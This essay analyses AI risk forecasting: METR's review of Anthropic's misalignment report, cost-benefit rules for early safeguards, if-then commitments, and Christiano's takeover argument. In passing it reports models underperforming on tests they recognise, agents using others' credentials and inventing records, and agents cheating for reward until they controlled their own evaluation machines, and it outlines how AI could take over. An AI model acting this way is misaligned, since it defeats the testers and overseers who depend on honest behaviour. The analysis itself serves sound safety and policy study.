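METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's reasons in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. They thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief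 and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability stops being a reassurance once the capability grows. Suppose that a model would have to become M times as capable before it was dangerous, and that capability doubles every d days. The reassurance then lasts for

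T = d × log₂(M)

If time horizons double every 129 days, as METR estimates, a twofold margin lasts 129 days and a tenfold margin lasts about 14 months, so making the margin five times as large adds only about ten months. These figures give only a rough timescale, because nobody has measured the margin M for the ability to sabotage a company or evade its monitoring, and the length of software tasks is only a rough substitute for that ability.

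Checking the claim takes some of that time. Anthropic's report covered the period to 15 July 2026, and METR's review appeared 97 days later. On the trend of time horizons doubling every 129 days, they grow by about 70% in 97 days.

METR had reached a similar judgement in May 2026, when it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because other evidence showed that the model couldn't do such research in key fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web. Anthropic may have raised the rating because limited capability had become less reassuring, or because it had assessed the risk more carefully.

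Safeguards could protect people for longer than a model's limited abilities do. But anyone who relies on them is predicting that they will keep working as models get stronger, and that the company will keep them in place.

### Whether findings carry over to later models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next case is bad at 1/(k + 2) after k good ones. After ten safe generations, that chance would be one in 12, or about 8%. The rule assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and someone who expects a sudden change would reject that assumption. It also assumes that testers would have noticed if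 an earlier model had been unsafe.

Testers may find it harder to notice problems in stronger models. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models that recognise a test may deliberately perform badly on it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, warns that models may easily identify a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

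OpenAI also compared how models behaved in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what many people would expect. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for choosing the safer of two models, though not for estimating how often either would misbehave.

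Several kinds of evidence would make it more reasonable to apply today's findings to later models:

- Developers use earlier models to predict how often a new one will misbehave, and the predictions prove accurate for several generations, including after a large increase in training compute.
- Test results keep matching behaviour in real use. OpenAI has different models continue the same real conversations, which makes comparison easier, although mistakes in simulated tools can still reveal that the setting is artificial.
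- Researchers train faults into models on purpose, and testers who don't know about the faults keep finding them as the models get stronger.
- AI agents that search for rare failures stop finding kinds that the ordinary tests had missed. OpenAI's agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

Developers can also specify how far they think a finding extends. Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would apply to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). If a later model falls outside that scope, the developer has to make the case again.

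Evidence that AI can't do something needs the same checks. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. They take this as early evidence that AI can't yet do open-ended research, and they plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models.

Alarming findings may not carry over to later tests either. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that after the 2026 incidents, Anthropic strengthened its test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is therefore a poor forecast of how often later tests will affect outsiders. But cutting off access doesn't make a model less reckless, so testers still need to check whether newer models would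 behave the same way if they had access.

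## Deciding before the forecast is settled

Companies and governments have to choose safeguards before anyone knows how capable later models will be, or which of today's test results will still apply to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to dangers that safeguards would have reduced.

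For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. That limit doesn't count the compute a reasoning model uses while it answers, so the rules may miss some of the models they were meant for. The opposite mistake can happen when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can recall the model after that, even if a test later finds a danger.

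Waiting may also bring less evidence than people hope. Developers withhold much of what they know about their training data and internal tests, and few outsiders can afford to repeat a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A rule for acting early

A simple way to make the choice is to compare the cost of preparing now with the harm that preparing would avert:

act now if p × e × L > c

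Here p is the chance that the capability arrives within the safeguard's lead time, e is the share of the harm that preparing now would prevent, L is the expected loss if the capability arrives and nobody has prepared, and c is the cost of preparing. L already accounts for the chance that the capability causes no harm. If the capability would cause a loss of 1,000 in one case out of ten and no loss in the others, L is 100.

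The rule counts a capability only if it arrives within the lead time, because a later arrival leaves time to reconsider. Preparing can still help when the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready. If a safeguard takes five years to build and the capability is four years away, starting now leaves people unprotected for one year, rather than the five years they would face if work began when the capability appeared.

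Suppose preparing costs $1 billion (c), the capability would cause $100 billion in losses if it arrived and no one had prepared (L), and preparing would avert 20% of those losses (e). Preparing would then avert $20 billion if the capability arrived, so it is worth its cost when the probability of arrival (p) is above 1/20, or 5%. In general, the threshold for p is c / (e × L).

| Change to the example | Threshold for p |
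|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The cost rises to 5 | 25% |
| The cost falls to 0.1 | 0.5% |
| The loss rises to 1,000 | 0.5% |
| The loss falls to 10 | 50% |
| Preparing averts half of the harm | 2% |
| Preparing averts 1% of the harm | 100%, so it is never worthwhile |

It helps to work out the threshold before arguing about the forecast. If one person puts p at 10% and another at 60%, both should prepare when the threshold is 5%. If the cost rises to 5, the threshold becomes 25%, which lies between their estimates, so their disagreement affects the decision. The last row shows why it isn't enough to argue about how likely and how bad a danger is. A measure that hardly reduces the harm can fail the test even when the danger is certain.

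If a government can't afford every measure that passes, it can rank them by the harm each prevents per unit of cost, p × e × L / c.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, a number that people put into such calculations. An insurer can predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they understand the physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

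Those judgements vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero.

A good record on other questions doesn't show whose figure to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overestimates the chance of every disaster rarer than that, yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to detect this under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess isn't such a reason.

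This criticism applies much more to L than to p. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy if the milestones are well defined and informative about real work. A government could therefore forecast when AI will be able to break into company networks, use past attacks to estimate the loss, and apply the rule without any figure for extinction. The rule is much harder to justify when most of L comes from extinction.

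A range of estimates can still settle some of those decisions. Suppose a measure is worth adopting if the risk of extinction is above 0.1%. Both medians from the tournament are higher than that, so a government wouldn't have to choose between them. If another measure is worth adopting only when the risk is above 20%, both medians are far too low to justify it. But if the threshold is 1%, the decision depends on which forecast the government uses, because the experts' median is above 1% and the superforecasters' is below it. The range also reflects only disagreement among forecasters, not mistakes they share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the superforecasters' figures are far too high.

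A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about something that has never happened. They answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers first. That principle is reasonable for bans, but it gives little reason to oppose measures such as better computer security, which restrict hardly anyone.

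Another commenter pointed out that L should be the loss without the safeguard. If astronomers were sure to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be almost zero, but that would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. For AI, "without safeguards" is hard even to define, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The first commenter accepted this but wanted a check that the policies would also be good enough if the risk were high.

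### Very large losses and false alarms

The rule is open to Pascal's mugging, since almost any measure passes if L is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this problem arises even without counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

The same arithmetic can justify opposite policies. One person says that a national pause would prevent a catastrophe, and another says that it would let a more reckless developer take the lead. Each can claim a small positive e for their own policy, and a huge L then makes both policies look essential. They disagree about whether e is positive or negative, and a larger L doesn't help settle that.

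A useful check is to apply the rule to a loss of a familiar size, such as a bad flu season or a week without banking. If the measure passes, nobody needs to argue about extinction. If it passes only when L includes a trillion future lives, the decision depends on a number nobody can verify, and the evidence for e has to be correspondingly strong.

People also worry about false alarms, and the rule does produce many. If a government prepares whenever p is 5%, what it prepares for won't arrive in time in 19 cases out of 20. In the main example, this policy just breaks even, because twenty preparations cost 20 in total and the one that is useful averts a loss of 20.

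The harm from false alarms may be greater, because people who have seen several may take the next warning less seriously. If each false alarm makes later safeguards 10% less effective, five of them reduce e from 0.2 to about 0.12 and raise the threshold from 5% to 8.5%.

False alarms do less damage when the government can stop early. Suppose a safeguard costs 10, with L and e as before, and p is 30%. Its expected benefit is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it isn't worth committing to the whole programme. But suppose the first year costs only 1, and by the end of it new evidence will either raise p to 80%, with probability one-third, or lower it to 5%. If p rises, the government pays the remaining 9 for an expected benefit of 16. If p falls, it stops and has lost 1. This plan gains about 1.3 on average, while committing to the whole programme at the start loses 4.

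The result assumes that the government can stop and that a year's evidence will be informative. An expiry date makes the first assumption more likely to hold, because the measure then ends unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

Developers make reversible and irreversible choices too. A company that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them next month, but once it publishes them, it can't take them back. Delay does keep the model from researchers and small firms with little money, who get some of the largest benefits from open models.

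### How much evidence a policy needs

When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues took a similar position that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that highly committal policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risk.

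Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect the dangers that are hardest to study. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily test a model for openly hateful statements but may miss subtler bias.

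A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Even Laplace's simple rule would have put the chance of failure on the tenth launch at one in 11.

Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They complain that the 2024 article didn't disclose five authors' industry ties. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument, but they don't show it's wrong.

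Casper and colleagues propose holding two kinds of regulation to different standards. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation helps produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures. By its authors' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

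Process regulation is usually cheaper but prevents less harm directly. With L at 100, a reporting rule that costs 0.05 and averts 1% of the harm has a threshold of 5%, the same as the main example. The reports can also improve later decisions, but the rule is worth little if nobody reads them. Casper and colleagues call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is easier to accept for registering a model than for paying outsiders to assess every one.

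Newsom had also asked for expert advice, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) provided it the following June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They accept a much wider range of evidence than harm that has already happened, including simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and comparisons with other technologies. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. That example is easier than most questions about AI, because physicists understand how the weapon works, while people disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe.

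Bommasani and colleagues also recommend policies that generate evidence. Companies would publish more about their safety practices and tests, the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a reporting system would collect cases of harm after a model's release. Bommasani's group therefore agrees with Casper's about much of what governments could do first, but the two groups still disagree about how much evidence should come before a costly restriction.

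Their case for acting early relies partly on the history of the internet. Researchers were already writing about its security problems in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program meant only to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. The network's basic design still changed little, and its weaknesses became much harder to fix once businesses and the public depended on it. But if early choices last, early mistakes in regulation will last too, and that risk is the other half of the evidence dilemma.

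Like a list of failed predictions, the historical cases are also a selective sample. Writers chose tobacco, fossil fuels and internet security partly because the warnings about them were right. These cases show that waiting for proof can be very harmful, but not how often warnings about new technologies turn out to be correct.

### If-then commitments

One way to act under uncertainty is to decide in advance what would justify a costly measure. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues called for a blueprint that matches possible developments to policy responses. The publication Transformer noted that this closely resembled an if-then commitment, under which certain safeguards must be in place if an AI model has a certain capability.

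Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argues that people can adopt if-then commitments without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent, as long as they agree on which safeguards a given situation would require. Someone who expects a capability next year can sign the same commitment as someone who thinks it will never arrive, because the second person doesn't expect to have to act on it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky suggests six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

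The trigger has to come early enough for the safeguard to be ready in time. If a capability doubles every 129 days, as METR estimates for time horizons, and the safeguard takes a year to prepare, the capability will grow about sevenfold in that year, so the trigger should be at about a seventh of the dangerous level. If the developer tests its models only every three months, a model could pass the trigger just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one, so the trigger should be at about a twelfth. With the same testing schedule and a doubling time of 88.6 days, it should be at about a 35th. An if-then commitment therefore requires a forecast of how fast the capability will grow, but not of when it will arrive.

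Most large developers' safety frameworks use this form. These examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at least one of the frameworks has changed since.

| Company | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model could create unprecedented new ways to cause severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a set standard |
| Anthropic | A model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse | Apply a stricter standard of security, deployment safeguards, or both |
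| Meta | A model reaches the "high" risk level | Don't release it |
| Amazon | A model reaches a critical capability threshold | Don't release it publicly without appropriate safeguards |

In 2025 several companies acted on their commitments before they had proof of danger. In February, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, set below the critical level. These cases show that a commitment can change what a company does, but they don't show that the safeguards worked well. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, later turned out not to have covered its contractors' chats.

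### How the commitments fail

An if-then commitment protects only against the dangerous models that its test catches. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, perhaps because they underperform on tests they detect, the safeguard averts half as much harm and the threshold for p doubles.

Measurement can also be too slow or too imprecise. Even in a later review, METR couldn't be sure whether Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 had crossed the company's threshold for faster AI progress. One remedy is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules that out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This catches more of the dangerous models but also causes more false alarms.

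A company can also change the commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic called the policy a voluntary framework and said it had learned a great deal about its benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. By July the company had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

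A critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that the earlier policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, which made the switch to a conditional one "massive". Anthropic's reason for the switch still has some force. If one company pauses and its rivals reach the same capability a few months later, the pause averts little harm, so e is small and pausing is hard to justify. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise.

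The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests testing for this kind of drift by asking what triggers people would have written in 2020. Its list includes deceptive behaviour and pretending to share human goals. According to the post, models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, and no pause has followed. But nobody made those commitments, and it is easy to choose triggers after seeing what happened. Some may also have been poor choices, since a model that deceives people in an experiment isn't necessarily able to cause a catastrophe.

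A company may have good reason to revise a threshold, because an early one may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Loosening a threshold just as the company's models approach it is more suspicious. A law that applies to every developer would remove the excuse of competition and make a pause more effective. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, so outsiders can at least see more of what companies have promised. A company could make its promises harder to drop by giving six months' notice before it loosens a threshold and applying the old threshold to any model already in training.

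## Two arguments assessed from start to finish

In August 2025, two White House advisers said that events had refuted predictions of rapid AI progress. In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said there was a high risk that AI would take control of the world within three years. We can test both arguments by following the same steps in the same order: state the claim, establish what AI could do at the time, project the trend, check what was driving it, look at how past predictions turned out, trace the path to harm, and decide what to do.

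### August 2025: "GPT-5 refuted the predictions"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after heavy publicity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in MIT Technology Review that the launch had technical faults, and that OpenAI cut off access to its older models without warning, then quickly reversed the decision. GPT-5 set records on benchmarks, but many people felt, perhaps unfairly, that it was a step backwards in everyday use.

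David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the predictions of doom had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another senior White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now effectively disproved. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. GPT-5 disappointed its users.
2. A disappointing flagship model shows that AI is progressing slowly.
3. If AI is progressing slowly, AGI isn't close.
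4. If AGI isn't close, the warnings were wrong and governments can set them aside.

The first step fairly described what many users felt. The third depends on how slow the progress is and on what "close" means. In August 2025, nobody could have disproved a forecast of AGI by the end of 2027, though new evidence could have made it less likely. The fourth step misdescribes many of the people giving warnings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the core of the argument had never been that the danger was imminent.

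The second step is the weakest, because disappointment measures the gap between a product and what people expected of it. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. An unreleased OpenAI model had also just reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Wildeford's *GPT-5* points out that the reasoning models o1 and o3, which came out after GPT-4, had already shocked people. By August, users had therefore already seen much of the progress since GPT-4, and those who compared GPT-5 with o3 were judging only the last four months of it.

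The best estimate of the trend came from Ryan Greenblatt, who published an update to his forecasts that month. He put the doubling time of METR's horizons at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run, which is equivalent to growth of 6.5-fold, 3.9-fold and 3.3-fold a year. He thought the faster pace of 2025 might be a one-off jump that came with o3. METR's figures are consistent with that, since a rise from 94 minutes to 137 in 113 days implies a doubling time of about 208 days. He expected a doubling time of 170 days over the next two years.

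Greenblatt had still lengthened his timelines. At the start of 2025 he had thought that developers might soon get very large gains from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and that horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by August, but they fell far short. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He told a reader on the Redwood Research blog that most of this change came from the year's evidence as a whole and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

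Lowering the probability from 25% to 15% roughly halves the odds. By Bayes' rule, Greenblatt was therefore treating the year's evidence as about twice as likely in a world where automation was further off. Coming close to a refutation, say by lowering the probability to 1%, would take evidence 33 times as likely in that world. A botched launch and some unhappy users are far weaker evidence than that.

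The sceptics could have made a better argument about what was driving progress. Greenblatt suspected that GPT-5 wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI was getting weak returns from pretraining. Reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model might then bring diminishing returns too. But compute and investment were still growing quickly, so only one of the causes of progress looked weaker.

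The record of past predictions gave reason to discount both sides. Company leaders usually promise too much too soon, so Altman's promotion of GPT-5 was a poor standard for judging it. But claims in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall had also been poor forecasts.

The advisers' argument also left out how AI capabilities lead to harm. An AI can help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon without being AGI. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against weapon-making three months before GPT-5 came out.

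Many precautions would still be worthwhile if the chance fell from 25% to 15%. The safeguard in the earlier example was worthwhile at any chance above 5%, so either figure would justify it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, went further and told Lovely that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were three decades away.

A careful reader in August 2025 should therefore have concluded that AI was improving at or somewhat above its long-run pace, that the most extreme forecasts had become less likely, and that there was no good evidence of a plateau. The advisers were partly right about the first half of 2025. Most of the 20 safety researchers and advocates Lovely interviewed said they had come to expect dangerous AI somewhat later than before, but a shift of that size is far from disproving their forecasts.

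### What happened in the following year

Extending the trend from GPT-5 would have given a time horizon of about 8 hours by August 2026 if the horizon doubled every 210 days, or about 15 hours if it doubled every 135 days. GPT-5 scored higher on METR's later task set, so the same projection from that score gives about 12 to 23 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours in April, four months before the projected date.

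The doubling time from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview was about 112 days, though given the interval on the Mythos Preview measurement, it could be anywhere from 61 to 192. Greenblatt's central estimate of 170 days was probably too long. But the eight-hour horizon he had thought possible by August 2025 came about six months later than that, with Claude Opus 4.6. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the step from GPT-4 to Mythos 5 a huge amount of progress for a little over three years.

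The advisers' reasoning would have been just as poor if progress had stopped. If investors had panicked in September 2025 and horizons had stayed at three hours, Sacks and Krishnan would have looked right, but they still couldn't have foreseen a financial crisis from users' complaints about a chatbot. Greenblatt's reasoning was much better than theirs, but his central estimate still turned out too slow. He had attached probabilities, named the one-off jump as a possibility, and given a 25% chance to a path that needed doublings every 96 days, so he had allowed for the faster progress.

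Two parts of the 2025 dispute remain unresolved. Nobody can yet judge the claim that AGI wasn't imminent, because AI still can't do everything people can. Greenblatt's 15% estimate is for a date two years away.

By November 2026 opinion had reversed, and many forecasters had shortened their timelines after METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought most of these changes were in the right direction but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of only a possibility.

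### November 2026: "a high risk of an AI takeover"

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. He began the first of three public lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

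That gives the claim a date and a fairly clear outcome, but "high" is vague. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and no reference class, so any number is a personal opinion. He has given several numbers, which rest on different conditions:

- In Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), from September, he estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over the next year and 15% over three years, all things considered.
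- In a November interview, which Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes at length, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.
- In the same interview he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.
- In the first lecture he compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can.

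The coin flip is a conditional claim, so quoting it as his forecast would be a mistake. His September figures imply a risk of about 11% over the second and third years if the first passes safely. Raising the first-year risk from 4% to 10% and keeping the 11% gives about 20% over three years, which is one reasonable reading of "high".

The table sets out his premises, mainly from the September statement and the interview.

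| Premise | Kind of claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and some agents cheat and cover it up | Current evidence | Training methods, tests and the Hugging Face attack |
| AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years | Forecast | Recent results in mathematics and computing, METR's study, OpenAI's prediction of 18 months |
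| If it does, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade, and so superintelligence | Conditional | Evidence that he calls very uncertain |
| If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it | Conditional | Theory, and small-scale cases of misbehaviour |
| Companies and governments won't be ready to notice the danger and stop in time | Forecast | Present weaknesses in security and oversight |
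| Most people could then die | Possibility | Reasoning about what AI systems in control might do |

Only the first premise rests mainly on what AI systems have already done. The evidence about current capability is strong but uneven. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI now completes about 40% of them acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier. That gain of at least 3.5 in log-odds is enormous for a single year, but AI still fails most of the jobs, and a system that beats people at almost everything would have to do far better.

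Christiano projects the trend by analogy with mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. If the same thing happened in machine learning, AI would start improving itself very quickly. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes that he accepts the comparison is limited, because machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power for experiments. Testing an idea for training a model often requires a data centre, unlike checking a proof. However, automating AI research is a major goal of very wealthy companies.

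He also told the audience that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming within four years. That goes too far, because OpenAI's own spending plans and the limits on power and chips are evidence that progress could slow within that time, even if they may not stop it.

METR's study of Anthropic is the main evidence for the claim that AI is now driving its own progress. According to Infobae, Christiano raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, though he had low confidence in the data. The new evidence therefore doubled his odds, a change about as large as Greenblatt's in 2025 but in the opposite direction. He complained that companies hold the key information. Several other forecasters relied on the same study, so their agreement adds little evidence.

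Well-informed people still disagree about the capability. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Christiano's record makes it harder to dismiss his warning as habitual alarm. He says the most obvious error in his past predictions was that AI moved much faster than he expected. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But a record on the speed of progress can't show whether he is right about a takeover. His financial interests can't show that either. Infobae relays Gizmodo's observation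 that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, and its view that it would be cynical to reduce the warnings to that motive. Christiano runs one such organisation, the Alignment Research Center, but in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

The path from capability to harm is the most disputed part. Christiano argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents cheated to get a good score and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin say two main steps were missing: the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles, and they didn't aim for complete control. Those steps would turn a serious security incident into a takeover, so the attack supports the early part of Christiano's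 story much better than the end. He told BetaKit that the incidents so far had done only "very small-scale" harm.

Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's alarm, lists several ways a similar incident with a stronger model could end better. The AI might get its reward and stop trying to control anything else. It might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how strongly the mostly decent behaviour of current AI systems suggests that later ones would treat people well. Christiano replies to "just shut it down" that a shutdown needs many people to agree, and that AI systems could interfere with it. Someone could also steal a dangerous model that its developer had withheld, and run it with fewer precautions.

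Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, rejects the whole story while accepting that AI may already amount to a kind of AGI. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan compares the risk of extinction to the risk that aliens will land tomorrow, and blames science fiction for people's fear of it. But a fear that comes from science fiction can still be justified, and companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. Kaplan's argument is stronger when he contrasts AI with nuclear and biological weapons, whose dangers people understand well. Nobody has that understanding of how a superintelligence would behave, and the uncertainty is a problem for confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

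### Putting numbers into Christiano's argument

The product formula multiplies three probabilities: that AI capable of overpowering human institutions exists by November 2029 (the capability), that such a system tries to overpower them (the dangerous behaviour), and that safeguards then fail. The ranges below are illustrations. They don't come from Christiano or from data.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low | Range of the result if this factor were known |
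|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability arrives | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.5% to 15% |
| Dangerous behaviour, given the capability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% to 11% |
| Safeguards fail, given both | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.7% to 10% |
| All three together | 0.3% | 24% | 80 | Not applicable |

The low result is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3%. The high result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24%. The last column fixes one factor at a middle value, the geometric mean of its low and high figures, and leaves the other two uncertain.

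With these ranges, uncertainty about the chance that safeguards fail adds most to the spread of answers. Knowing that chance would reduce the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest from 80 to about 13. Knowing whether the capability will arrive would reduce it only to 30, although most of the public argument is about that question.

This ranking depends entirely on the ranges. Erdil's 20% is below the lowest figure for the capability, though it is for a slightly earlier date and a somewhat different event. If the capability's range ran from 0.05 to 0.8, its high figure would be 16 times its low one, making it the largest source of uncertainty. Each end of the overall range, 0.3% to 24%, assumes that every factor is at its extreme, so the range is not a confidence interval. The calculation also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to seize power.

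The formula can also show what someone has to believe to accept a given estimate. If the capability has a 50% chance of arriving, Christiano's September figure of 15% requires probabilities of 0.5 for dangerous behaviour and 0.6 for failed safeguards, the top of both ranges. Someone who accepts the 15% therefore has to accept those high probabilities too, not just that AI is improving quickly.

A careful reader in December 2026 should conclude that a takeover within three years is a serious possibility, and that the public evidence doesn't establish whether the risk is nearer 1% or 20%. Christiano's reasoning is much better than the advisers'. He defines the outcome, separates what he expects from what would happen on the fastest path, and admits how uncertain he is. But his headline claim is stronger than the evidence for his later premises justifies.

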